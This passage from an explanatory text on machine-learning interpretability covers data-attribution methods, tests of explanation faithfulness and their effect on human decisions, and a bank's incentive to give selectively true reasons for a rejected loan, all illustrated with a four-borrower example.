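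Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a simpler model. For each applicant, the bank looks up past borrowers with the same values for the three features, takes the share who repaid as the chance of repayment, and lends if that chance is at least 50%. Of the four borrowers on record with the input 010, one repaid and three defaulted, so the estimate for the rejected applicant is 25%.

The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining, which removes one training example, fits the model again and records how the output changes. Removing one defaulter leaves one repayer among three borrowers, so the estimate rises by 8.33 percentage points to 33.3%. Removing the repayer lowers the estimate by 25 points to zero. No single removal gets the applicant the loan, but removing two defaulters does, because it leaves one repayer and one defaulter and raises the estimate to 50%.

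The scores for single borrowers do not show this. Adding two of these scores to the estimate gives 25 + 8.33 + 8.33 = 41.7%, which is still a rejection. But removing the second borrower adds 16.7 points, twice as much as removing the first, because each remaining borrower counts for more once the first is gone.

A wrong record can affect a decision more than a superfluous one. If one of the three defaulters had really repaid and the bank had recorded it wrongly, correcting that error would give two repayers out of four, which would be enough for approval. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, found a similar difference with image classifiers trained on the 50,000 labelled pictures of CIFAR-10. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training pictures was enough to make the classifier get the image wrong, and mislabelling 35 pictures had the same effect.

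### Estimating a removal without retraining

Leave-one-out retraining takes one new model per training example, which is easy with four borrowers and hopeless with a large neural network. Influence functions estimate the same change from the trained model alone. Koh and Liang treat removal as a loss of weight. Each of the *n* examples has a weight of 1/n in the average error that training minimises. The method calculates how fast the model's output changes as one example's weight shrinks slightly, and extrapolates to a weight of zero:

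change in output from removing z ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) measures how strongly example *z* pulls on the model's parameters. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average error curves around the fitted parameters. Its inverse converts the pull into a change in the parameters, and the gradient ∇f converts that change into a change in the output.

The only parameter in the four-borrower model is its estimate, 0.25. With half the squared difference as the error, the pull is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 for a defaulter and 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 for the repayer, and H is 1. Dividing by four gives estimated changes of +6.25 points for removing a defaulter and −18.75 points for removing the repayer. The exact changes were +8.33 and −25 points. Both estimated changes are a quarter too small in magnitude because the calculation divides by four when only three borrowers remain.

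A refinement, the one-step Newton approximation, divides the estimate by one minus the example's share of the fit, here 1 − 1/4, and gives both numbers exactly. With 1,000 borrowers, the uncorrected error would be only 0.1%. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) omit the correction from their method in *TRAK* because they found it made little difference.

However, more data does not make influence scores more accurate for large groups. If 250 of 1,000 borrowers had repaid, removing 500 of the defaults would raise the estimate to 50%, but the influence scores would predict 37.5%, the same as for removing two of the three defaults in the small example.

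*How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) uses influence functions to look for the smallest set of examples whose removal would reverse a decision. Its basic procedure ranks the examples by estimated effect and adds up the effects until the total crosses the threshold. The procedure would fail for the rejected applicant, reporting that no such set exists, because removing all three defaults adds an estimated 18.75 points and brings the total to 43.75%, still below the threshold.

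The method did better on real text classifiers. On film reviews, an improved version found a set for 78% of the test cases when the features were word counts, and retraining confirmed nearly all of them. The sets contained 151 reviews on average, but one misclassified review depended on a single training example that merely shared some of its vocabulary. Yang and colleagues suggest that people could use such sets to contest a decision, for instance a student given a poor grade by an automated essay marker. The method did worst on essays, however, finding a set for only about one in ten.

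These tests used logistic regression, for which influence functions work well. Koh and Liang likewise found a close match with retraining for a logistic regression that recognises handwritten digits. The theory assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped error surface. Neural networks have no such surface, and their training often stops early. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (2026) adds that a neural network's Hessian has no well-defined inverse, and that computing one is impossible at scale. With a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid storing it by calculating only its product with one vector at a time, which takes about as much computation as a gradient.

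### Following the training run, or trying many subsets

TracIn, introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020), needs no Hessian. It follows the training run and credits each example with the changes in test error that occur when training uses it. Suppose the bank starts with a 50% estimate of the chance of repayment and updates a running average as it reads its four records, with the repayer first. The estimate goes from 50% to 100%, then to 50%, 33.3% and 25%. The repayer gets +50 points. The scores depend on the order of the records, so the three defaults get −50, −16.7 and −8.3 points even though their records are identical.

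This ideal version requires training on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic because it would be far too slow. The practical version uses a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it multiplies the gradient of the training example's error by the gradient of the test case's error and scales the product by the size of the training step. It then adds up the results. The product is positive if a step that reduces one error also reduces the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints can make the estimates less accurate. According to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), the method also overstates the influence of outliers with very large gradients.

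Data Shapley applies the Shapley rule with training examples as the players. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, define the payoff of a group of examples as the performance of a model trained on that group alone. An example's value therefore depends on the learning algorithm, the measure of performance and the rest of the data. An exact calculation requires training a separate model on every possible group. Ghorbani and Zou instead estimate the values by adding examples in random order and stopping each round once further examples hardly improve the model.

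Datamodels attribute a model's output to training examples, much as LIME attributes it to features. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each test image, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts a network's output from which training images were in its half. On new random halves, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was above 0.99. Training each network took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so training all of them on a single processor would take about two months, but the same networks can be used for every test image.

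The table shows the results of these methods for the four borrowers. A positive score means that the record raised the estimate, so each score has the opposite sign to the change caused by removing the record.

| Method | Repayer | Each default | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | +25 | −8.3 | one retraining per example |
| Influence function | +18.75 | −6.25 | gradients and Hessian of the final model |
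| TracIn, repayer first | +50 | −50, −16.7 and −8.3 | gradients at several points in training |
| Data Shapley, starting from 50% | +39.6 | −21.5 | a model for every group, or a large sample of groups |
| Datamodel, random halves | +50 | 0 | retraining on many random subsets |

The datamodel gives the defaults zero weight because every half of the training set contains two borrowers, and the estimate is 50% if one of them is the repayer and 0% otherwise. It predicts the estimate for every half perfectly. For all four borrowers, it predicts 50% when the true figure is 25%. A datamodel is therefore safest for training sets of about the same size as those it learned from.

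### Scoring the predictions

People often judge data attribution by whether the top-ranked examples seem relevant. Park and colleagues consider this subjective and unreliable, and propose a test called the linear datamodeling score. The tester draws random subsets of the training data, trains a model on each, and records its output for one test case. The attribution method's scores for the examples in each subset are added up to predict that output. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, averaged over many test cases. A score of 1 means the method ranks all the subsets correctly, and 0 means it does no better than guessing. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets and trained five models on each to average out the randomness of training.

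A method can get a perfect score and still be wrong about a particular decision. For the two-borrower subsets, the influence function predicts estimates of 37.5% with the repayer and 12.5% without, but the actual values are 50% and 0%. The order is right, so the method scores 1, yet it wrongly predicts that the applicant would still be rejected if two defaults were removed. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) identifies a related limit. Examples can interact in different ways and still have the same individual scores, so a test that only adds up those scores cannot distinguish the cases.

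TRAK, a method developed by Park and colleagues, is a substitute for datamodels that needs less computation. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around its final parameters, which turns the problem into a logistic regression with gradients as inputs. It uses a random projection to compress each gradient from millions of numbers to far fewer, then applies a formula much like the influence function. Finally, it averages the results over several models trained on random subsets and sets small scores to zero. In Park and colleagues' tests, TRAK predicted about as well as datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation.

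*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) brought the scores close to 1 by computing the influence function exactly, working backwards through every step of the training run. When a random 1% of the training data was removed, the method scored 0.96 for an image network on CIFAR-10, where existing methods reached 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it scored 0.97 on predicting the effects of removing fine-tuning data, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

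The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods. Training the same network twice on the same data usually gives two different models, and methods such as TRAK predict the average over many runs. Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix the data order and starting parameters, and predict how one particular model would have turned out. An applicant rejected by one particular model would want this prediction, but making it requires a record of the exact training run.

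Explaining each case with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, which came to 15 minutes for one CIFAR-10 image. TRAK was at least 20 times slower for a single image, but most of its work can be reused for the next one. MAGIC also needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard procedures do not. Its accuracy falls as more data is removed, because it adds up the effects of individual examples, as the influence function did for the pair of defaults.

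### Tracing the output of a language model

MAGIC's result for Gemma-2B concerns fine-tuning, the last and smallest stage of training. Most of what a language model learns comes from pretraining on a vast body of text. In June 2026, *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, by Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, still described finding the most influential training data for an output as a fundamental open problem.

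The size of models and datasets is no longer the main obstacle. Anthropic has used influence functions to estimate how a model would change if its training included one more copy of a given passage, and Zhang and colleagues report that this work has covered models with up to 52 billion parameters. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched a full pretraining corpus of more than 160 billion tokens for passages that influenced a model with eight billion parameters. *dattri-LLM* (2026) presents a library that runs 3.2 times as fast, on average, as the fastest existing ones, but it produces the same scores, so accuracy has not improved.

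Accuracy is harder to establish because nobody can retrain a large model hundreds of times to check. Results can be poor even on small models. The 2025 version of *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* replaces the inverse Hessian with an average over many slightly different sets of parameter values. On a language model with only 14 million parameters, its best linear datamodeling score was 0.11, after a wide search for good settings.

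Some researchers have changed the question to make it more manageable. Berdoz and colleagues reverse it by training the model slightly towards and away from one of its own outputs, then looking for the training texts on which its error changes most. This requires altering the model for each output instead of for each training text. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, sort a pretraining corpus into topics and add up each topic's influence on social reasoning. They then make the model unlearn selected parts of the corpus, with random text on the same topic as a control. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, are concerned that measuring influence on a single test sentence favours training texts with similar syntax over those with similar meaning. They use interpretable structures inside the model to attribute more abstract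 behaviour to training data.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler method, text matching. It works with OLMo, a family of language models whose developers publish all the training data. The largest version's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The system finds the longest passages of a response that occur word for word in the training data and keeps those with the rarest wording. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how many distinctive words they share with the conversation. The search is fast because the index lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so the system can find a phrase much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. On 98 real conversations, it took an average of 4.5 seconds per response.

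In one example, OLMo solved a competition problem that involved choosing four items out of ten, and OLMoTrace found the same calculation, with the answer 210, in the training data. This proves that the model had seen the line, but a model that had learned to calculate could have written the same thing without seeing it. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of the output, or even as evidence for it.

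*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) lists text similarity, influence functions and Shapley values as ways to associate an output with training examples. Influence functions and Shapley values estimate an example's effect on the output, which similarity does not measure. All four borrowers in the bank's records are identical to the applicant on every feature, but one raised the estimate and three lowered it. A similarity search can also miss influential examples. In Koh and Liang's digit classifier, some training images of a 7 lowered the model's confidence that another 7 was a 7, because they were written so differently from it. A search for the nearest images would not have identified them as harmful.

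The eight-billion-parameter study measured this gap for facts. Given the unfinished sentence "Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of", one can look for passages that state the answer, Paris, or for passages that make the model more likely to give it. The influence method was best at finding passages that affected the model, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the answer. The gap narrowed as models and training sets grew. Keyword search is therefore the better way to find a source for a claim, though the passages it finds may have had no effect on the model.

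### The same three techniques

Zhang and colleagues argue that feature, data and component attribution apply much the same methods to different objects. In all three, researchers either change something and observe the effect, use gradients to predict the effect, or fit a linear formula to the effects of many such changes. The table shows some of the counterparts.

| Technique | Features | Training examples | Internal parts |
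|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one and measure | covering part of an image | leave-one-out | ablation |
| Remove in groups and share the credit | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Gradient at one point | saliency maps | influence functions | attribution patching |
| Gradients along a path | integrated gradients | TracIn | attribution path patching |
| Linear formula fitted to many removals | LIME | datamodels, TRAK | COAR |

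The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls TracIn the integrated gradients of training-sample attribution, because both methods divide the difference between a baseline and the final result into contributions along a path. In the running-average example, the four contributions add up to −25 points, the change from the initial guess of 50% to the final 25%. But TracIn follows the actual training run, while integrated gradients follow a straight line through inputs that may never occur. *Integrated Influence* (2025) brings data attribution closer to integrated gradients by accumulating importance along a path from a chosen baseline. In a simulated regression with noisy training data, it beat both TracIn and influence functions.

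The parallel with feature attribution is weaker for removal. Removing a feature means choosing a replacement value, but removing a training example does not, because a learning algorithm can run on three borrowers instead of four. However, each example removed requires a new training run rather than one more query, and chance differences between runs can hide the effect of a single example.

Another difference is that an influence score, unlike a SHAP value, cannot be a share of the decision. A SHAP value is a share of the gap between the model's output for a case and its average output, but the influence scores of the four borrowers add up to zero: one is +18.75 and the other three are −6.25 each. This happens whenever training minimises the average error exactly, because the examples' pulls on the model then cancel out.

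Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their claim is proven only for features, where eight methods all fit a simple model near one case. For training examples and internal parts, it is still a hypothesis. They also discuss the view that the three fields have done well separately because they serve different purposes. Their comparison is most useful to people who design methods, who can find ideas to try in the gaps in the table. For example, Hessians are common in data attribution but hardly used for internal parts. The comparison is less useful for choosing an explanation. The rejected applicant could learn that an address in area A would have been enough under the bank's formula, or that two defaults were decisive under the four-borrower model, but couldn't work out either finding from the other.

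### When to ask about the data

Data attribution is most useful when someone suspects that the records are wrong. Ghorbani and Zou inspected training examples in order of their Data Shapley value, lowest first, and found the mislabelled ones early in all three datasets. In two of the three, leave-one-out scores did about as well as random inspection. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) looks for mislabelled digits by their self-influence, the effect of a training example on the model's error on that example. High self-influence is a reason to check a record but not to delete it. Among the four borrowers, the one who repaid has nine times the self-influence of each defaulter, simply because the other three defaulted. Deleting that borrower's record would reduce the applicant's estimate to zero.

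Copyright disputes can involve both whether a model's developer used a particular text and whether that text influenced a particular output. A word-for-word search of the training data, if the data is available, can show whether the developer used the text. For large models, the text's influence on an output can still only be estimated, and nobody can check the estimate by retraining the model.

Bias inherited from past decisions usually involves groups of records, so totals for groups are more useful than scores for single examples. Ghorbani and Zou estimated how much the patient data from each of 22 British health centres helped to predict colon cancer, and the value for the Nottingham centre was clearly negative. Age was the strongest predictor in the data as a whole, but in Nottingham the diagnosed patients were no older than the healthy ones. A bank could value the loan records of each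 branch or year in the same way, but not records it doesn't have. If its loan officers used to turn away most people with low incomes, nobody knows how many of those people would have repaid, and the model may have only the four borrowers to learn from.

Data attribution can help decide what data to collect next, but not reliably. Ghorbani and Zou improved a disease model faster by adding patients who resembled the most valuable existing ones than by adding patients at random. But *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the examples that have most influenced a model are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next, and describes explanation as the distinctive use of attribution.

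The rejected applicant is unlikely to obtain any of this, even if the bank could compute it quickly. If fitting a small credit model takes one second, a bank with 40,000 past loans could do a full leave-one-out analysis in about eleven hours. But the applicant cannot do this analysis by submitting applications, and other customers' loan histories are confidential. Even a complete list of influential loans would help only if the applicant could show that some of them were wrong or irrelevant, which would require knowing what happened to three strangers who defaulted.

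## Testing explanations when all parties want them to be accurate

Unlike the rejected applicant, the bank's data scientists have the formula and the loan records, and can run as many test queries as they like. When they look for faults in their own model, an inaccurate explanation only wastes their time, so they have good reason to test explanations before relying on them.

### Three cooperative jobs

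A developer debugging a model usually starts with a wrong prediction and needs a local explanation of it, which fast model-specific methods can provide. Developers need feature attributions if they suspect a shortcut, such as an image classifier recognising animals by the background, and data attributions if they suspect wrong labels in the training data. Their interests match those of the model's users until the release date approaches, when developers have an incentive to accept an explanation that looks sensible and stop searching.

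A scientist who fits a model to learn about the world, such as what predicts death after a stroke, needs a global explanation in terms of features. A model-agnostic method is convenient because the scientist can use it to look for the same pattern in several kinds of model. But an accurate explanation of the model is not enough, since the model may have learned noise.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, measured how often relationships found by querying a model hold in new patients. They trained eight models on patients from a large stroke trial and had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, query them and list relationships that doctors would not expect. Of 601 such relationships, 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. Of the relationships that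 the training data also supported, 33% held. An ordinary statistical search of the data did about as well, at 30%. The interests of scientists and of the people who will rely on their results can differ here, because a scientist who wants a discovery to publish may be tempted to skip the check on new patients.

A doctor using a diagnostic aid needs a local explanation that points to features, such as the part of a scan that triggered a warning. The maker of the aid can compute this explanation with or without the model's internals, and the doctor sees only the result. The doctor, the patient and the maker all want correct diagnoses, but the maker also wants to sell the aid. A heatmap that makes doctors more confident helps sales even if it doesn't help doctors notice the aid's mistakes.

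The same tests suit all three jobs. The tester randomises the model's weights, deletes the features listed in the explanation, plants a known flaw, and repeats everything with other random seeds and settings. The doctor's aid also needs a test with doctors.

### Randomising the model

An explanation that stays the same when the model changes cannot be about the model. Suppose the bank swaps two numbers in a copy of its formula, so that a high income adds 10 points and an address in area A adds 30. The rejected applicant still scores 30 and the average is still 50, but the Shapley value for income changes from −22.5 to −12.5 and the value for area from −5 to −15, while debt stays at +7.5. A standard letter that gives low income as the reason would not change, so it fails the test.

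In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to image networks. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in 17 steps, from output to input, and compared the saliency maps with the originals after each step. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, produced almost the same maps throughout. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Both methods' maps resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that doesn't use a model.

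In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of each handwritten digit.

After several steps of randomisation, the integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of the bird in the picture, although the correlation between the old and new signed scores had dropped to zero almost immediately. The outline survives because the method multiplies gradients by the input, so the picture remains visible whatever the gradients are. A developer who judged the maps by eye would have missed the change in the scores.

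Whether a method passes the test also depends on the task. *Sanity Checks* used ordinary pictures, while *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on those images. When a picture contains a single object, even a poor map will probably highlight it, so the test has little to detect. Failing on one task is therefore a reason to distrust a method for similar tasks, but not for all tasks.

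### Deleting the named features

A method can pass the randomisation test and still identify the wrong features. A deletion test replaces a feature identified in the explanation, keeps the others fixed and measures how much the output changes. The tester must choose the replacement value. The table shows the rejected applicant's score, originally 30, after deleting one feature in three ways.

| Deleted feature | Average over both values | Value of approved applicant 111 | Value of rejected applicant 000 |
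|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 55 | 80 | 30 |
| Low debt | 25 | 30 | 20 |
| Address outside area A | 35 | 40 | 30 |

When each deleted feature is replaced with its average, deleting income raises the score by 25 points, deleting debt lowers it by 5 and deleting the address raises it by 5. The Shapley values predict changes of +22.5, −7.5 and +5. The signs are right, and the first two predictions are each off by 2.5 points because the Shapley rule splits the interaction between income and debt. An explanation that attributed the rejection to debt would fail this test, because deleting debt lowers the score.

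The result depends on the replacement value, as integrated gradients depends on the baseline. With the values of applicant 111, debt does not matter, and with those of applicant 000, only debt matters. The model and the explanation are the same in all three columns. The last column compares the applicant with another rejected one, and a bank that used it would discard a good explanation because the test was flawed.

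The same difficulty arises with images. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the replacement value. Deleting pixels also produces pictures unlike any in the training data, so the output may fall because the picture is strange rather than because it has lost information.

The opposite test keeps only the named features and replaces the rest. It can reverse the ranking, as in this example adapted from *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. A missed payment adds 3 points by itself. Deleting the short history lowers the score by 4 and deleting the missed payment lowers it by 3, so an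 explanation that names the short history scores higher on the deletion test. Keeping only the short history adds nothing and keeping only the missed payment adds 3, so an explanation that names the missed payment scores higher on the opposite test.

Both results are correct, because deletion measures whether the score depended on a feature, while retention measures whether the feature was enough to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues show that three common measures of faithfulness can each contradict the others in this way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites experiments in which a method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another, and recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree.

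### Planting a known flaw

In a deletion test, testers compare an explanation with the model's outputs without knowing in advance what the right explanation is. They can know it if they build a fault into the model themselves. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs on pictures in which every bird had a sky behind it and every dog a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it matched 97% of pictures showing only sky or bamboo to the animal paired with that background.

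Most of the 15 attribution methods they tried highlighted the background. Thirteen scored between 0.44 and 0.70 for similarity to an ideal map that marked the whole background and nothing else, on a scale where 1 means identical. The other two scored below 0.1. The methods were much less useful for finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues reversed 10% of the training labels and compared the maps for a mislabelled picture with those from a network trained on the correct label. The maps had a similarity between 0.73 and 0.99, so a developer could hardly have told them apart.

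"Debugging Tests for Model Explanations" asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. When the explanations came from gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating fell from 4 for a sound model to 2 for one that relied on image backgrounds. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both models. People gave low ratings to models with other faults mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. This may be partly due to the task, since many people can recognise a dog's breed without help.

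The researchers knew to look for the background flaw. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations when the tester doesn't know which flaw to look for. In one experiment, a network estimated bone age from hand X-rays, and all the training images of children before puberty carried a hospital tag. On X-rays with the tag, the heatmaps highlighted it, but they also did so for a sound network that did not use the tag. On X-rays without the tag, the heatmaps gave no conclusive sign that anything was wrong.

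A study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, had a similar result. Only one type of explanation led participants to conclusively reject the faulty models, and only when the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. That type measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user supplies, so the user must already suspect a particular shortcut.

Liu and Yang's more recent test had much better results. They planted one flaw in each of 24 copies of their stroke models and mixed the copies with the eight sound models. The flaws included reversed risk factors and groups of patients whose risk the model underestimated. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times using only queries. It found the flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models and listed it first in 68 of those. All three failures were on the model with the smallest reversal.

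However, the instructions named the three kinds of flaw to look for, so the test does not show how well the language model would find a kind it had not been told about. A short program that Liu and Yang wrote for these flaws found all 24. The audits also produced many other complaints. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of these against criteria they had set in advance, and 60% failed. Most of those that failed described real effects that were too small to pass, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model.

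A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Karvonen and colleagues note that results for language models trained to have hidden behaviours can vary a lot with the training method, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to natural flaws. A method that misses a large planted flaw is a poor choice for debugging, but one that finds it may still miss smaller or less expected flaws.

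### Repeating with other seeds and settings

A single run of any of these tests may succeed or fail by luck, so the tester should repeat it. The simplest way is to change only the random seed of the explanation method. If the main reason given in the explanation changes, the tester needs more samples. If it changes with a setting, such as the width of LIME's neighbourhood, the tester should report that setting with the explanation.

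Another test repeats the explanation after changing the case slightly. Bodria and colleagues define stability by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the input, and taking the largest ratio among similar cases. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, made 20 slightly altered copies of each case and recorded both the average and the largest change in the explanation. They tested LIME, KernelSHAP and a method that deletes single features on 32 datasets. Explanation quality was not always related to how well the model predicted, and depended more on the dataset. Developers therefore need to run the tests on their own data, even for a method that did well elsewhere.

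Stability alone doesn't show that an explanation is accurate, because a letter that gives everyone the same reason is perfectly stable. Similar applicants may also need different explanations. The rejected applicant and someone who differs only by living in area A are on opposite sides of the bank's threshold.

Retraining a model with a new random seed may produce an equally accurate model that relies on different features. This is no problem for a developer repairing one particular model, but it should worry a scientist, who wants a pattern that does not depend on the seed.

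### Whether explanations improve decisions

A faithful explanation may still not help a doctor. To test whether an explanation helps, researchers compare people who see only an AI's prediction with people who also see an explanation. If they compared the second group with people who had no AI, they would attribute the prediction's benefit to the explanation.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists by 2.8 percentage points, though only 34 of them improved and 20 did worse. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's predictions, but adding saliency maps brought no further significant gain. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted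 Decision-Making* (2026) separated the cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong. The table compares the three studies.

| Participants | Accuracy with prediction alone | Accuracy with explanation added |
|---|---|---|
| 76 dermatologists | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| 35 neurosurgeons | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Small study, AI right | 64.8% | 62.0% |
| Small study, AI wrong | 33.7% | 33.7% |

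The last row matters most for a diagnostic aid, because an explanation should above all help people notice the AI's mistakes. The study found no such benefit, but it was too small to rule out a modest one.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. The gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for further experiments, because studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways.

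*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues that results are mixed because an explanation can improve a decision only if it contains relevant information that the person lacks. The paper reanalyses two earlier experiments. All three types of explanation helped people detect deceptive texts, but they hardly helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they added little to what people could already see. The paper suggests first testing people without explanations to learn what information they lack, which would be inexpensive for the maker of a diagnostic aid.

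If the maker instead makes the explanations more convincing, people may be less likely to outperform the AI. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found that letting people intervene in the concepts a model used did not significantly improve their accuracy and could make them trust the model too much.

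Asking people which explanation they like cannot replace measuring their decisions. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) had laypeople rate six styles of explanation for decisions such as a rejected loan. No style was best overall, and the ratings could not have shown which explanations were faithful.

### Why several explanations can pass

These tests can rule out a method that ignores the model, names irrelevant features or misses an obvious flaw, but they cannot identify one correct explanation. For the rejected applicant, the Shapley values and the counterfactual about the address both change when the bank's formula changes, and both agree with the scores the model gives to edited applications. Yet the Shapley values rank the address last among the three features, while according to the counterfactual, changing the address would be enough for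 approval.

More precise measurement would not settle this. Shanklin and colleagues compared eight published measures of faithfulness and argue that the word does not specify what an explanation claims about the model. "Income: −22.5" could be a claim about income's share of the score, the effect of changing the income, or which feature matters most. Someone has to choose the claim before anyone can test it, and the right choice depends on what the explanation is for.

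A developer looking for errors can use explanation methods that disagree, because each explanation only suggests something to test. If one method points to the applicant's address, the developer can change the address in a few hundred applications and count how many decisions change. If a heatmap highlights the bamboo behind a dog, the developer can put the dog in front of a sky and see whether the classification changes. A false lead takes a little time to rule out, and another method may reveal an error that the first one misses. The developer can confirm a fault without deciding which explanation was best.

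This works less well when there are many false leads. GPT-6 Astra listed an average of 17 problems per audit for the sound stroke models, more than for the flawed ones. Liu and Yang suggest having a program check each reported problem against the model before a person reads it. An empty list also doesn't prove that a model is sound, particularly if nobody knew what kind of flaw to look for.

The doctor is in a weaker position than the developer. A doctor with a patient waiting doesn't have time to try five methods and follow up each result, and so has to rely on the one explanation on the screen. The maker chose that explanation, possibly from several that passed the same tests but would have given the doctor different impressions.

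## When the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests

Like the maker of a diagnostic aid, the bank can choose among several explanations of its decision that would all pass every test its data scientists could run. The maker gains when doctors reach correct diagnoses, but the bank gains nothing when a rejected applicant learns that a different address would have been enough for approval.

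### Both sides of the loan dispute

In the loan dispute that Bordt and colleagues describe, the customer wants to contest the rejection as discriminatory and asks for the reasons. The bank foresees that the customer may use the reasons this way, so it has little incentive to reveal how the model works and a strong incentive to give an explanation that nobody can contest.

Suppose the applicant belongs to an ethnic minority whose members mostly live outside area A. The ten points for an address in area A might then support a claim of discrimination, so the applicant hopes to read, "With an address in area A, you would have received the loan." The bank would rather write, "With an income of at least €40,000, you would have received the loan." Both sentences are true, since input 011 scores 40 and input 110 scores 80. The applicant's lawyer would be just as selective, and would not mention that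 a higher income was worth five times as many points as an address in area A.

The two sides share some interests. If a clerk had mistyped the income, the bank would also want to find the mistake, because it earns money from sound loans. The bank may also have an innocent reason for keeping its letter short. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that outsiders with enough explanations may be able to reconstruct a model, and five well-chosen scores would be enough to work out this bank's formula.

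*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, by Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, lists profit and the provider's own beliefs as motives besides concern about lawsuits. A lender that also sells savings plans, for example, might favour explanations that mention savings. The paper is mainly about technically correct explanations that the provider picks despite knowing that another would serve the recipient better.

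### What each true sentence costs the bank

The incentive can be strong. Suppose a letter that cites the address carries a 5% chance of a €20,000 claim, an expected cost of €1,000. If the letter cites income instead, few applicants will suspect anything, so the chance falls to 0.5% and the expected cost to €100. By citing income, the bank saves an expected €900 without lying.

Now suppose selective reporting carries a penalty of €50,000, and the chance of detection is *p*. Citing income costs the bank 100 + 50,000*p* on average, and citing the address costs 1,000. Honesty is cheaper only if

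p > (1,000 − 100) / 50,000 = 1.8%

Even a detection rate of 1.8% may be difficult to reach, because an omission is hard to notice. The applicant receives a true sentence about income and has no sign that a second sentence, about the address, was left out. With a penalty of €5,000, the required rate rises to 18%. With a penalty below €900, honesty would be less profitable than omission even if detection were certain.

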